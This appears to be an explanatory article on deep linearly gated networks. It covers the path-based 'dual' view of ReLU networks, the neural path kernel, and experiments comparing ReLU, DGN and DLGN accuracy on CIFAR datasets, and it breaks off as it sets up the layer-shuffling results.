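# Deep linearly gated networks: Chandrashekar Lakshminarayanan's use of duality to disentangle ReLU networks

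## Splitting a ReLU network into gates and paths

A deep linearly gated network (DLGN) is a pair of neural networks. The first is purely linear and determines which units of the second are switched on. Chandrashekar Lakshminarayanan began the research that led to it with Amit Vikram Singh at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Palakkad, and moved to IIT Madras in 2021. Arun Rajkumar, also of IIT Madras, joined them for *Explicitising the Implicit Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks via Duality* (2022).

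Each hidden layer of a neural network takes weighted sums of its inputs, which is a linear step, and then applies a fixed non-linear function to each sum. If every layer were linear, the whole network would reduce to a single weighted sum of the input, and one could interpret its coefficients much as one does in a regression. With a non-linear step in every hidden layer, only the last layer can be interpreted this way, and the hidden outputs it adds up are themselves hard to interpret. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2021) call this long-standing problem entanglement in *Disentangling Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units Using Duality*. Entanglement is also usually thought to be why deep networks work, because it lets each layer build more complex features from the previous layer's. Lakshminarayanan and Singh therefore ask whether the two steps can be separated without losing much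 accuracy.

### The ReLU as a gate

The most common non-linear function in neural networks is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A hidden unit first computes a weighted sum $q$, its pre-activation. The ReLU outputs $q$ if $q$ is positive and zero otherwise. This output equals the product $q \cdot G(q)$, where the gate $G(q)$ is 1 when $q > 0$ and 0 otherwise. Written this way, all of the non-linearity is in the gate.

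In an ordinary ReLU network, the same incoming weights determine whether a unit is on and what it outputs when it is. Fiat, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Decoupling Gating from Linearity*, saw no strong theoretical reason for this and used separate weights for each, calling the result a gated linear unit (GaLU). They proved that a network with one hidden layer of these units, whose gating weights are random and never trained, can memorise $m$ random examples of dimension $n$ with roughly $m/n$ units, close to the minimum possible. The best comparable bound they knew for ordinary networks was roughly $m^2/n$. They did not claim that the two kinds of network train alike, and they noted that sharing the weights helps on some problems. Still, the result made it plausible that random gates are good enough and that the learning happens in the linear part. Lakshminarayanan and Singh came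 to nearly the opposite view for deeper networks.

### Features and values of a path

To get there they needed a description of all the gates in a deep network at once, which they set out in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* (2020). Take a fully connected network with $d_{in}$ inputs, $d-1$ hidden layers of $w$ units each, and one output. A path starts at one input, goes through one unit in each hidden layer, and ends at the output. There are $P = d_{in}w^{d-1}$ of them. Each path has two numbers attached:

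- its feature, $\phi(x,p)$, is the input signal where the path starts, times the product of the gates along it
- its value, $v(p)$, is the product of the $d$ weights along it

Since gates are 0 or 1, the feature is zero as soon as one gate on the path is off. Otherwise it is just the input signal, and the path is active. Collecting these numbers over all paths gives two vectors of length $P$, the neural path feature and the neural path value, and the network's output is their inner product:

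$$\hat y(x) = \langle \phi(x), v \rangle = \sum_{p=1}^{P} \phi(x,p)\,v(p)$$

The proof just expands the output one layer at a time. The output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. Each of those is a gate times a pre-activation, and each pre-activation is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. Repeating these substitutions back to the input gives a sum with one term for each path.

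A network with two inputs and one hidden layer illustrates the split into gates and paths. Let the input be (2, 1). Hidden unit $a$ has weights (1, −1), so its pre-activation is 1 and it is on. Hidden unit $b$ has weights (−1, 1), so its pre-activation is −1 and it is off. The output weights are 3 for $a$ and 2 for $b$.

| Path | Input signal | Gate | Path feature | Path value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
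| first input → $a$ → output | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 6 |
| second input → $a$ → output | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 × 3 = −3 | −3 |
| first input → $b$ → output | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 × 2 = −2 | 0 |
| second input → $b$ → output | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 0 |

The two active paths contribute 6 and −3, so the output is 3. In the ordinary layer-by-layer calculation, unit $a$ outputs 1 and unit $b$ outputs 0, so the output is again 3 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 3.

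The path values are the same for every input. Only the path features change, through the raw input signal and the gates. *Deep Gated Networks* (Lakshminarayanan and Singh, 2020), an earlier paper that introduced the path view, uses this to identify a dataset that a ReLU network without bias terms cannot fit: a point $x$ with label 1 and the point $2x$ with label −1. Doubling the input leaves every gate unchanged, so the path feature and the output must both double.

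The formula puts the gates and inputs in one vector and the weights in another. The network is still not linear in its weights, because each path value is a product of weights. Paths also share weights, so training cannot change their values independently. One of the 2020 test networks, for handwritten digits of 784 pixels, had four hidden layers of 128 units. It had about 210 billion paths to each output, but only about 150,000 weights to set their values.

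### Two ways of measuring similarity

Lakshminarayanan and Singh then connected the path features to an existing theory that uses kernels to describe how wide networks train. A kernel is a function that measures the similarity between two inputs. A kernel method predicts the label of a new input from the training labels, using those similarities to weight them.

The neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), compares two inputs through gradients. The gradient of the output at $x$ lists how much the output would change if one nudged each weight, and the NTK is the inner product of two such lists:

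$$\text{NTK}(x,x') = \sum_{\theta} \frac{\partial \hat y(x)}{\partial \theta} \cdot \frac{\partial \hat y(x')}{\partial \theta}$$

The sum runs over every weight $\theta$ in the network. If it is large, a training step that corrects the output for one input also changes the output for the other. For squared error and very small steps, the vector of errors $e$ on the training set follows $\dot e = -Ke$, where $K$ is the table of NTK values for all pairs of training inputs. In a network of ordinary size, $K$ changes during training, which makes the equation hard to use. As the width goes to infinity, $K$ becomes constant during training, and Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, proved that a sufficiently wide, fully trained ReLU network makes almost the same predictions as a kernel method with a fixed NTK. The conditions for this result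 are far from everyday practice. *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) lists several, including infinite width, an infinitesimal learning rate, unlimited training time and weights that barely leave their starting values.

The neural path kernel (NPK) compares path features instead. Grouping the paths by the input node they start from gives

$$\text{NPK}(x,x') = \langle \phi(x), \phi(x') \rangle = \langle x, x' \rangle \cdot \text{overlap}(x,x')$$

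The overlap is the number of paths from any one input node that are active for both inputs. In a fully connected network, this number is the same for every input node.

In the small network above, the inputs (2, 1) and (4, 1) both turn unit $a$ on and unit $b$ off. Their overlap is 1, so their NPK is their inner product, 2 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 9. The input (1, 2) turns $a$ off and $b$ on. Its inner product with (2, 1) is 4, but the two inputs share no active path, so their NPK is zero.

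The main theorem of the 2020 paper links the two kernels. It assumes a setup in which the gates come from outside and stay fixed, while training adjusts only the weights. Each weight starts at $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$ with equal probability, independently of the gates, and $\sigma$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{w}$. Then, as the width $w$ grows,

$$\text{NTK}(x,x') \to d \cdot \sigma^{2(d-1)} \cdot \text{NPK}(x,x')$$

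With one hidden layer ($d = 2$), one can check the constant by hand. For a unit that is on for both inputs, the gradients for its incoming weights contribute its squared output weight times $\langle x,x'\rangle$, which is $\sigma^2\langle x,x'\rangle$. The gradient for its output weight contributes the product of its two pre-activations, which is also $\sigma^2\langle x,x'\rangle$ on average. Each shared unit therefore contributes $2\sigma^2\langle x,x'\rangle$ on average, and the number of shared units is the overlap. The general proof works the same way. The random signs make the cross-terms between different paths average to zero, each path paired with itself gives $d$ terms of size $\sigma^{2(d-1)}$, and the remaining variance falls at least as fast as $d^3/w$.

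For fixed gates and very wide layers, the gates and the inputs determine how the weights will train. An ordinary ReLU network does not meet the theorem's independence condition, because the same weights set both the gates and the path values. Lakshminarayanan and Singh defend the assumption by arguing that activations hardly change during training in the infinite-width limit, and by reporting that it made no significant difference in their experiments whether the two sets of weights started out identical or independent. This is reasonable support for using the theorem as a guide, but the theorem describes learning with fixed gates and does not cover how a network of ordinary size learns its gates.

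### The deep gated network experiments

Lakshminarayanan and his coauthors studied how gates are learned through experiments with a setup they called the deep gated network (DGN), which has two networks of the same shape. The gating network is an ordinary ReLU network that receives the input and produces gates. The weight network is made of GaLUs, each of which multiplies its own weighted sum by the gate of the matching unit in the gating network. The weight network produces the prediction. Some of the papers call the gating network the feature network and the weight network the value network. They stated that the DGN was a tool for studying gates, not a replacement for ordinary networks.

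There are several ways to set the gates. With fixed random gates, the gating network keeps its random initial weights. With fixed learnt gates, one first trains an ordinary ReLU network, copies its weights into the gating network and freezes them, then trains the weight network from a new random initialization. One can also train both networks together. This requires soft gates, because a 0/1 gate has zero gradient almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot adjust it. The soft gate is the sigmoid of $\beta$ times the pre-activation, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The 2020 experiments used $\beta = 4$.

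The main test used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network had four convolutional layers followed by global average pooling, which averages each filter's output over the whole image. Lakshminarayanan and Singh trained each version five times and averaged the best test accuracy from each run. They compared these results with the accuracy of a pure kernel method, which Arora and colleagues had computed for infinitely wide convolutional networks.

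| Setup | CIFAR-10 test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fixed random gates, trained weights | 67.09% |
| Gates and weights trained together in separate networks | 77.12% |
| Infinite-width kernel | 77.43% |
| Fixed learnt gates, weights retrained from scratch | 79.68% |
| Ordinary ReLU network | 80.32% |

*Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels* (2019), from the same year as the kernel result, reported 89% for another fixed kernel, with a different form of pooling and mirrored copies of the images, so kernel methods were not limited to 77%. The 77.43% also comes from an 11-layer architecture, not from the network in the other rows, but this mismatch matters little. Arora and colleagues tested kernels with global average pooling from 3 to 21 layers deep, and all scored between 70.47% and 77.43%, above the random gates and below the learnt ones.

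Arora and colleagues had found that their ordinary convolutional networks beat the matching infinite-width kernels by about 5 to 6 points, but they could not say why. Lakshminarayanan and Singh used the comparison to investigate this gap, and found that the networks that beat the kernel had learnt gates. They argued that finite width alone cannot explain the gap, because the network with random gates is also finite and does worse than the kernel. Learning useful hidden-layer outputs cannot explain it either, because the weight network's hidden layers also train when the gates are random. In a second experiment, they trained an ordinary network for 60 epochs (passes through the training data), saved it every ten, and used each saved copy as a source of fixed gates. Accuracy rose with every later copy, from 72% with gates from the first to 79.43% with gates from the last.

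Training gates and weights together in separate networks gave 77.12%, slightly below the kernel, and only 74.57% with plain stochastic gradient descent. The grouping of results used to explain the gap leaves this method out. The method still beats random gates by a wide margin, which is consistent with the claim that learning the gates helps, but it does not show that learnt gates are always enough to outperform a kernel.

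The authors concluded from the fixed-gate result that "almost all useful information is stored in the gates". When they discarded every trained weight in the weight network, kept only the pattern of gates and trained new weights, accuracy fell by 0.64 of a percentage point. They took this to mean that the original path values were replaceable but the gates were not. The wording is a little strong, because the new weights were learned from the full labelled training set, and the same training with random gates already reaches 67%, where guessing would give 10%. *Deep Gated Networks* reports the reverse experiment, which froze the weight network at random values and trained only the gates. It reached 56% on CIFAR-10, against 71% for an ordinary ReLU network with the same layers but no global average pooling. A safer reading is that good gates separate a good network from a mediocre one, and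 that suitable weights are easy to find again once the gates are in place.

On easier data there is less to separate. For handwritten digits, random gates already gave 96.02%, learnt gates 97.82% and the ordinary network 98.14%.

If the gates hold most of what distinguishes a trained network, then they are what we need to interpret. The DGN does not make this easier, because its gating network is an ordinary ReLU network. A gate in the first hidden layer depends on a weighted sum of the input, but a gate in the fourth depends on the outputs of three layers of ReLUs, so the original entanglement remains. Lakshminarayanan and Singh wrote in 2021 that the dual view, their name for the path description, had shifted the problem of interpretability from gradients to gates. They proposed removing the ReLUs from the gating network, which turns a DGN into a DLGN.

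## Building a linearly gated network and measuring its accuracy

The gating network of a DLGN has no ReLUs, so each layer multiplies the previous layer's pre-activations by a weight matrix and passes the result on unchanged. The gates still control a separate weight network, as in the DGN, but Lakshminarayanan and Singh gave that network a constant vector of ones instead of the image. The image can therefore affect the output only through the gates. Using the constant input did not reduce accuracy in their tests.

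### The layer equations

Take a network with $d-1$ hidden layers. Let $W_\ell$ be the weight matrix of layer $\ell$ in the gating network and $U_\ell$ the matching matrix in the weight network. The gating network computes the pre-activations:

$$q_0 = x, \qquad q_\ell = W_\ell\, q_{\ell-1} \quad (\ell = 1, \dots, d-1)$$

The weight network computes the prediction:

$$h_0 = \mathbf{1}, \qquad h_\ell = G(q_\ell) \circ (U_\ell\, h_{\ell-1}), \qquad \hat y(x) = U_d\, h_{d-1}$$

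Here $G$ is the 0/1 gate, applied to each pre-activation separately, and $\circ$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The gating network has no $W_d$ because it makes no prediction of its own.

Substituting the first equation into itself gives $q_\ell = W_\ell \cdots W_1 x$, so every pre-activation is a weighted sum of the input, with coefficients given by the product of the matrices. Lakshminarayanan and Singh call this primal linearity. Dual linearity is the path formula from the 2020 work, $\hat y(x) = \langle \phi(x), v \rangle$, in which the output is linear in the path features. With a constant input of ones, a path's feature is 1 if the path is active and 0 if not, and the path values come from the $U$ matrices alone. *Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Lorik, Ramaswamy and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proves by induction over the layers that the layer-by-layer calculation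 and the sum over paths always agree.

Neither property makes the prediction linear in the input. The gates sit between the two linear parts, and they are step functions.

If the gating network is convolutional, its other operations have to be linear too, so Lakshminarayanan and Singh replaced max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch, with average pooling. They kept batch normalisation, which rescales and shifts a layer's values. After training, the scale and shift are fixed, so each pre-activation is still a weighted sum of the input plus a constant.

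A DLGN needs a second set of weights, nearly as large as the first. According to *Deep Networks Learn Features from Local Discontinuities in the Label Function* (Banerjee, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2025), a forward pass takes less than twice as much computation as in a ReLU network with the same number of hidden units. When the papers compare a DLGN with "the same" ReLU network, the two have the same layers and widths, but the DLGN has almost twice as many weights. A DGN also has two sets of weights, so comparing a DLGN with a DGN better isolates the effect of the gating ReLUs.

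### One forward pass by hand

A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two units and one output is small enough to calculate by hand. Its gating matrices are

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its weight matrices are

$$U_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad U_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad U_3 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

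For the input (2, 1) and hard 0/1 gates, the calculation is:

| Layer | Pre-activations in the gating network | Gates | Weighted sums in the weight network | After gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Second hidden | (2, −1) | (1, 0) | (3, −1) | (3, 0) |

The output is 2 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 6. The path view gives the same answer. Of the eight paths, the four through the first unit of the second layer are active. Two of those contain a zero weight, and the other two have values 2 and 4.

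The product $W_2W_1$ has rows (1, 0) and (−2, 3), so the first unit of the second layer is on when the first input is positive, and the second unit is on when three times the second input exceeds twice the first. One cannot write the second-layer gates of a ReLU network this way.

Removing the gating network's ReLUs changes the output for the input (−1, 2). The first-layer pre-activations are (−3, 2), and the linear gating network passes both numbers on. The second layer gets (−1, 8), its gates are (0, 1), and the output is −2. A DGN with the same weights would replace the −3 with zero, so its second layer would get (2, 2), both gates would be on, and the output would be +2. Because the two networks compute different functions, one cannot convert a trained ReLU network into a DLGN by deleting its ReLUs, and has to train the DLGN itself. Lakshminarayanan and Singh describe the DLGN as a rearrangement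 of a ReLU network's computations and "not an alternative architecture per se", which is a fair account of where the idea came from.

### Training the two networks together

Both networks start from random weights and train together on the weight network's prediction error. Training them together requires soft gates, as in the DGN, so $G(q)$ becomes $1/(1+e^{-\beta q})$ during training.

The constant $\beta$ sets how sharp the gates are. In the example above, the output for (2, 1) is 5.87 with $\beta = 4$ and 5.9997 with $\beta = 10$, compared with 6 with hard gates. A very large $\beta$ brings back the original problem, because the sigmoid is then almost flat except very close to zero, so the gating weights get almost no gradient. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried values from 1 to 100, found 4 to 10 suitable, and used 10 throughout.

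The rest of the training setup is ordinary. The small networks used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.0003 and batches of 32 images. The large ones used stochastic gradient descent with momentum 0.9 and batches of 128. Their learning rate was 0.01 for the first 400 steps, 0.1 up to step 32,000, 0.01 up to step 48,000 and 0.001 up to step 64,000. The 2022 paper also gives the length of training as 32 epochs, but 64,000 batches of 128 amount to about 164 passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The two figures agree only if an "epoch" there means 2,000 steps, so the step counts are the better guide for anyone repeating the experiment.

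### Accuracy on small photographs

Lakshminarayanan and Singh tested the DLGN on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset of similar images in 100 classes. They used three architectures: a network with four convolutional layers, the 16-layer VGG-16, and the 110-layer ResNet-110, which has skip connections that carry a block's input around the block. In the results below, the weight networks of both the DGN and the DLGN receive only ones as input.

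| Architecture | Dataset | ReLU network | DGN | DLGN | DLGN accuracy as a share of ReLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer | CIFAR-10 | 80.5% | 77.5% | 75.4% | 93.7% |
| Four-layer | CIFAR-100 | 51.8% | 47.3% | 48.0% | 92.7% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 93.0% | 87.0% | 92.9% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-100 | 73.4% | 70.5% | 61.5% | 83.8% |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 93.2% | 87.8% | 93.4% |
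| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-100 | 72.7% | 70.8% | 62.7% | 86.2% |

According to the abstract of the 2021 paper, the DLGN recovers "more than 83.5%" of the ReLU networks' performance. This figure comes from the lowest ratio in the last column, 61.5 divided by 73.4, and is not the DLGN's accuracy. The ratio is a lenient measure, since random guessing on CIFAR-10 would recover 11% of VGG-16's performance. Error rates show a larger gap. On CIFAR-10 the DLGN roughly doubles them, from 6.4% to 13.0% for VGG-16 and from 6.0% to 12.2% for ResNet-110. On CIFAR-100 they rise by about 40%.

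In the four rows for the two large architectures, between three quarters and nine tenths of this loss appears between the DGN and the DLGN. On CIFAR-10, for example, separating the gates from the weights lowers VGG-16's accuracy by 0.6 of a point, and making the gating network linear lowers it by another 6.0. In the four-layer network, separation causes the larger loss, and on CIFAR-100 the DLGN even scores slightly above the DGN. Presumably, removing the ReLUs from the gating network matters less when it has only four layers of them.

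The two papers describe the ordinary VGG-16 differently. According to the appendix of the 2021 paper, Lakshminarayanan and Singh put average pooling into it as well, to make the comparison fair. The 2022 paper says it has max-pooling, yet lists the same accuracies, 93.6% and 73.4%. One description is probably wrong, though two different networks could match to a decimal place on both datasets. If the ReLU network and the DGN kept their max-pooling, the 6.0-point drop combines the effects of losing ReLUs and losing max-pooling. The ResNet-110 result avoids this problem because the standard version for CIFAR images has no max-pooling to remove, and it still lost 5.4 points.

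### Dual lifting

A purely linear network classifies images poorly, but it can provide the gates for a network that classifies them fairly well. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues explain this with what they call dual lifting. The gating network produces a modest number of layer outputs, which act as gates that turn paths on and off. The gates determine a vector with one entry for every path, and the weight network takes a weighted sum over this much longer vector. In the hand-worked example, four gates determine eight path features, and larger networks have far more paths than gates.

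To measure the effect, they trained several simple networks alone and then trained DLGNs with gating networks of the same type. Each cell below gives the accuracy before and after lifting.

| Network being lifted | VGG, CIFAR-10 | VGG, CIFAR-100 | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | ResNet, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One linear layer | 30.6 → 84.9 | 10.5 → 56.3 | 30.6 → 80.1 | 10.5 → 49.8 |
| Deep linear | 37.8 → 87.0 | 15.4 → 61.5 | 38.9 → 87.9 | 16.9 → 62.5 |
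| Deep linear with max-pooling | 88.3 → 92.1 | 61.8 → 69.1 | 84.6 → 89.5 | 57.0 → 66.9 |

Accuracy rises from 37.8% to 87.0%, but a large gain is expected when a non-linear classifier replaces a linear one. The one-layer baseline is even weaker because it averages each filter's output over the whole image, and for a linear filter that average depends on little more than the image's mean colour.

An experiment from 2021 is better evidence that the path structure matters. Lakshminarayanan and Singh took a ReLU network with a single convolutional layer, whose gates also depend linearly on the image, and combined 16 separately trained copies. After 2,000 epochs the ensemble reached 72.2% on CIFAR-10. A VGG-16 DLGN whose gates for each layer came from a single linear step reached 84.9%. Both used 16 sets of shallow gates, but the DLGN multiplied them along paths, while the ensemble only combined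 the predictions of its 16 networks. The two also differ in other ways, such as batch normalisation and joint training, so the paths don't account for the whole 12.7-point gap.

The same experiment weakens the 2022 paper's comparison between a one-layer ReLU network, with 62.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the shallow DLGN, with 84.9%. The ReLU network reached 62.2% after 200 epochs, but 70.0% after 2,000.

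The network in the last row of the table, a DLGN with max-pooling, has the best results but is the hardest to call linear. It comes within 1.5 points of the ordinary VGG on CIFAR-10 and within 4.3 on CIFAR-100. (The 2022 paper's text gives 69.1% for CIFAR-10 and 92.1% for CIFAR-100. Its table has them the other way round, and only the table fits the stated gaps.) Lakshminarayanan and colleagues acknowledge that max-pooling is non-linear, but consider it benign because it acts directly on the input, whereas a ReLU acts on a weighted sum. In VGG, however, the pooling layers come after convolutions, so they also act on weighted sums. The maximum of two numbers can also be written using a ReLU, since $\max(a,b) = b + \max(a-b, 0)$. In a gating network with max-pooling, the gates after the first pooling layer no longer depend on a single weighted sum of the input, so primal linearity is lost.

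Max-pooling alone also accounts for much of the accuracy. The deep linear VGG with max-pooling, which has no gates and only one set of weights, scored 88.3% on CIFAR-10, above the fully linear DLGN's 87.0%. With ResNet, the deep linear network with max-pooling scored 84.6%, below the fully linear DLGN's 87.9%. A builder can therefore expect 87% to 88% on CIFAR-10 from a fully linear DLGN, since the 92% result comes from a less transparent variant.

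### Does a linear gating network need depth?

A product of matrices is a matrix, so depth seems unnecessary in a linear gating network. Lakshminarayanan and Singh made this point in 2020 about fully connected linear networks, where extra layers only re-parameterise the weights. One can therefore compute each layer's pre-activations directly from the input as $q_\ell = V_\ell x$, with a separate matrix $V_\ell$ for each layer. Banerjee and colleagues note that this change does not reduce the representational power of a fully connected DLGN.

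Lakshminarayanan and colleagues write that deep and shallow linear networks have the same representational power and differ only in how they train. In the convolutional tests, deep linear gating was still more accurate than shallow linear gating. With VGG, deep gating reached 87.0% on CIFAR-10 and 61.5% on CIFAR-100, compared with 84.9% and 56.3% for shallow gating. With ResNet, deep gating led by 7.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 12.7 points on CIFAR-100.

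The equal-power claim is safe for fully connected networks, but for convolutional ones it depends on the filter sizes. Two stacked layers of 3 × 3 filters, the size VGG uses, cover a 5 × 5 patch of the image, three cover 7 × 7, and pooling enlarges the patch further. A single convolution can match a deep stack only if its filter is as wide as the patch the stack covers. If the shallow gating networks used small filters, their late gates depended on a much smaller part of the image than those of the deep version, and this accounts for some of the gap. The larger gaps for ResNet, which has many more layers, would fit this explanation, but they would also fit a difference in training. Banerjee and colleagues found some independent evidence for a training difference in tests on synthetic data, where the first layer's gates changed relatively little when the gating network was a deep linear one,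 but not when the matrices $V_\ell$ were trained directly.

Lakshminarayanan and Singh end their 2021 paper with the question "Is DLGN a universal spectral approximator?" They wanted to know whether the gating network learns the right linear filters for a dataset, and whether the weight network learns the right way to combine the similarity measures that the gates define. They left the question open, with no formal definition or theorem.

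Whether a DLGN is a universal approximator is easy to settle, but the answer is not very informative. Without bias terms, a hard-gated DLGN whose value network receives a constant input cannot approximate every function, because doubling $x$ changes no gate and so $x$ and $2x$ give the same output. With biases, one hidden layer is enough, because the network is then a weighted sum of threshold units, and such sums can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. Whether gradient descent finds good filters is a more useful question, and the accuracy tables are the main evidence on it for images.

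### Later tests

Lorik and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2024 with a small network of five convolutional layers and 26 filters per layer.

| Network | CIFAR-10 training accuracy | CIFAR-10 test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network | 96.3% | 72.17% |
| DLGN, image given to the weight network | 85.3% | 73.2% |
| DLGN, constant input | 84.9% | 72.2% |
| Deep linear network | 42.3% | 40.79% |

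The DLGN matches the ReLU network here, but overfitting seems to have held the ReLU network back. The ReLU network fitted its training images much more closely than the DLGN did, yet it was no more accurate on new ones. Better models may not have this problem, so the match may not carry over to them. The DLGN also had nearly twice as many weights.

The gap returned with larger networks. In the same paper's tests on CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 scored 91% with ReLUs and 86% as a DLGN, and ResNet-110 scored 94% and 89%. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 scored 56.68% and 51.6%, and ResNet-110 scored 73% and 67%. These DLGNs did somewhat better than those of 2021, but on CIFAR-10 the ResNet-110 version still made nearly twice as many errors as the ReLU network. All of these networks reached 100% accuracy on their training images, so linear gates were flexible enough to fit the data, but the DLGNs generalised less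 well to new images than the ReLU networks did.

Published accuracy comparisons have not moved far beyond CIFAR, whose images are only 32 pixels wide. Banerjee and colleagues (2025) used synthetic and tabular data instead of larger images. The closest work at the scale of ImageNet, a much larger collection of full-size photographs, is *Tapping into the Black Box* (2025). In it, Satkiewicz argues that ReLU networks learn an implicit linear model and recovers image features from that model by modifying the gradient computation. The discussion under *It turns out that DNNs are remarkably interpretable*, a forum post about the paper, relates the method to the neural path kernel. However, Satkiewicz used ordinary pretrained ReLU networks, so the results don't show how accurate a DLGN would be on ImageNet.

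## Testing whether the weight network learns layer by layer

In the usual account of deep learning, each layer builds more complex features from those of the layer before. In an image classifier, early layers respond to edges and bars, later ones to simple shapes, and the last ones to whole objects. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) traces this idea to research on the visual system, which found a similar progression from simple to complex. Lakshminarayanan and Singh called this account the "standard and accepted view" of what happens inside a network.

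In 2021, Lakshminarayanan and Singh claimed that the weight network learns path by path rather than layer by layer. Its output is a sum over paths, so on this view training amounts to finding good path values for the gates it receives. But the output equals this sum however the weights are learned, so the sum alone doesn't support the claim. The weight network is also still a stack of layers, and they accepted that it might be building features from the image in the usual way. To test this, they removed two things that layer-by-layer learning seems to need. They gave the weight network a constant input, which leaves no image to build features from, and they applied the gates in the wrong order, so that simple features no longer come before complex ones. If the neural path kernel (NPK) governs how the weights learn, neither change should matter much.

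### Why the order of the layers drops out

The NPK depends on the overlap, the number of active paths from any one input node that two inputs share. In a fully connected network, a path counts only if every unit along it is on for both inputs. Let $G_\ell(x)$ be the vector of gates in layer $\ell$. The number of units in that layer that are on for both inputs is $\langle G_\ell(x), G_\ell(x') \rangle$. A path can combine any of these units in one layer with any of them in the next, so the numbers multiply:

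$$\text{overlap}(x,x') = \prod_{\ell=1}^{d-1} \langle G_\ell(x), G_\ell(x') \rangle$$

The small DLGN worked through by hand above has two hidden layers of two units. Its gates for the inputs (2, 1) and (1, 2) are:

| Layer | Gates for (2, 1) | Gates for (1, 2) | Units on for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Second hidden | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 |

The overlap is 1 × 1 = 1. The one shared path goes through the second unit of the first layer and the first unit of the second layer. Swapping the two layers' gates in the weight network changes which units the shared path goes through, but the overlap is still 1. A product doesn't depend on the order of its factors, so reordering the gates of equally wide layers never changes the NPK of a fully connected network. With fixed gates and infinite width, the NTK is a constant times the NPK, so the order doesn't affect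 training either.

The constant input has a similarly small effect. It replaces $\langle x,x' \rangle$ in the NPK with the input dimension $d_{in}$, which is the same for every pair of inputs, so the NPK depends on the inputs only through their gates. In the example, the NPK falls from 4 × 1 to 2 × 1.

Depth makes the kernel separate inputs more sharply because the kernel multiplies the layers' counts. Listing the gates of all layers in one long vector would give a kernel that adds the counts instead. Suppose that in each of four layers, a second input turns on half of the units that the first turns on. The first input is then twice as similar to itself as to the second under the sum, but 2⁴ = 16 times as similar under the product.

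### Convolutions and skip connections

Lakshminarayanan and Singh extended the kernel to two kinds of network that are more common for images. A convolutional network uses the same weights at every position, so paths that differ only in their position share one path value. The proof puts these paths into a bundle and adds up their features. Multiplying the sums for two inputs compares every position in one with every position in the other, and sorting the pairs by the distance $r$ between them gives

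$$\text{NPK}_{\text{conv}}(x,x') = \sum_{r=0}^{d_{in}-1} \sum_{i=1}^{d_{in}} x(i)\, x'_r(i)\, \text{overlap}(i, x, x'_r)$$

Here $x'_r$ is $x'$ shifted by $r$ positions, wrapping around at the ends, and $\text{overlap}(i,\cdot,\cdot)$ counts the shared active paths from input node $i$. The theorem assumes convolutions that also wrap around, followed by global average pooling. Because the sum covers every shift, shifting either input leaves the kernel unchanged. The authors call this rotational invariance, although the image is shifted, not turned. They note that earlier work found the same invariance in the NTK.

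This theorem supports shuffling less strongly than the fully connected one. Reordering the layers preserves the rotational invariance, as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues argue, but it can still change the kernel's values. A convolutional path can move only a short distance from one layer to the next. Suppose a row has ten positions, filters reach one position to either side, and an input turns on gates only at position 1 in the first layer, position 2 in the second and position 3 in the third. The path through 1, 2 and 3 is active. If the first two sets of gates are swapped, an active path would have to go through 2, 1 and 3, but the step from 1 to 3 is too long, so no path is active. Finding out whether shuffling is harmless in convolutional networks therefore takes an experiment.

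The other extension covers residual networks. A skip connection lets a path go either through a block of layers or around it, so $b$ skip connections give $2^b$ sub-networks, each with its own selection of blocks. Every path belongs to exactly one of them, and the NPK of the whole network is the sum of theirs:

$$\text{NPK}_{\text{res}}(x,x') = \sum_{J} \text{NPK}_J(x,x')$$

With three skip connections, the sum has eight terms.

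Lakshminarayanan and colleagues see this sum as a theoretical justification for an experiment by Veit and colleagues, who deleted layers from trained networks without retraining them. Deleting any one layer of a 15-layer VGG network reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to chance. Deleting one of the 54 blocks of a 110-layer ResNet made no noticeable difference, except that accuracy fell modestly when the block was one that shrinks the image. Deleting ten blocks left one path in 1,024, but the error rate was still only around 20%. On the kernel account, the intact terms of the sum compensate for the missing ones.

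The sum is consistent with this result but doesn't prove it. The theorem applies to training weights from a random start with fixed gates, whereas deleting a block from a trained ResNet changes the input to every later block, and so changes the later gates. Having many terms in the sum also doesn't guarantee that the half remaining after a deletion will classify well.

### The shuffling experiments

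For the main test, Lakshminarayanan and Singh used a network with four convolutional layers of 128 filters each. The four sets of gates can go into the weight network in 24 orders. Lakshminarayanan and Singh trained a separate network for each of the 23 orders that differ from the original and averaged the results. They trained the gates and weights together from scratch. The columns below show the weight network's input and the order of its gates.

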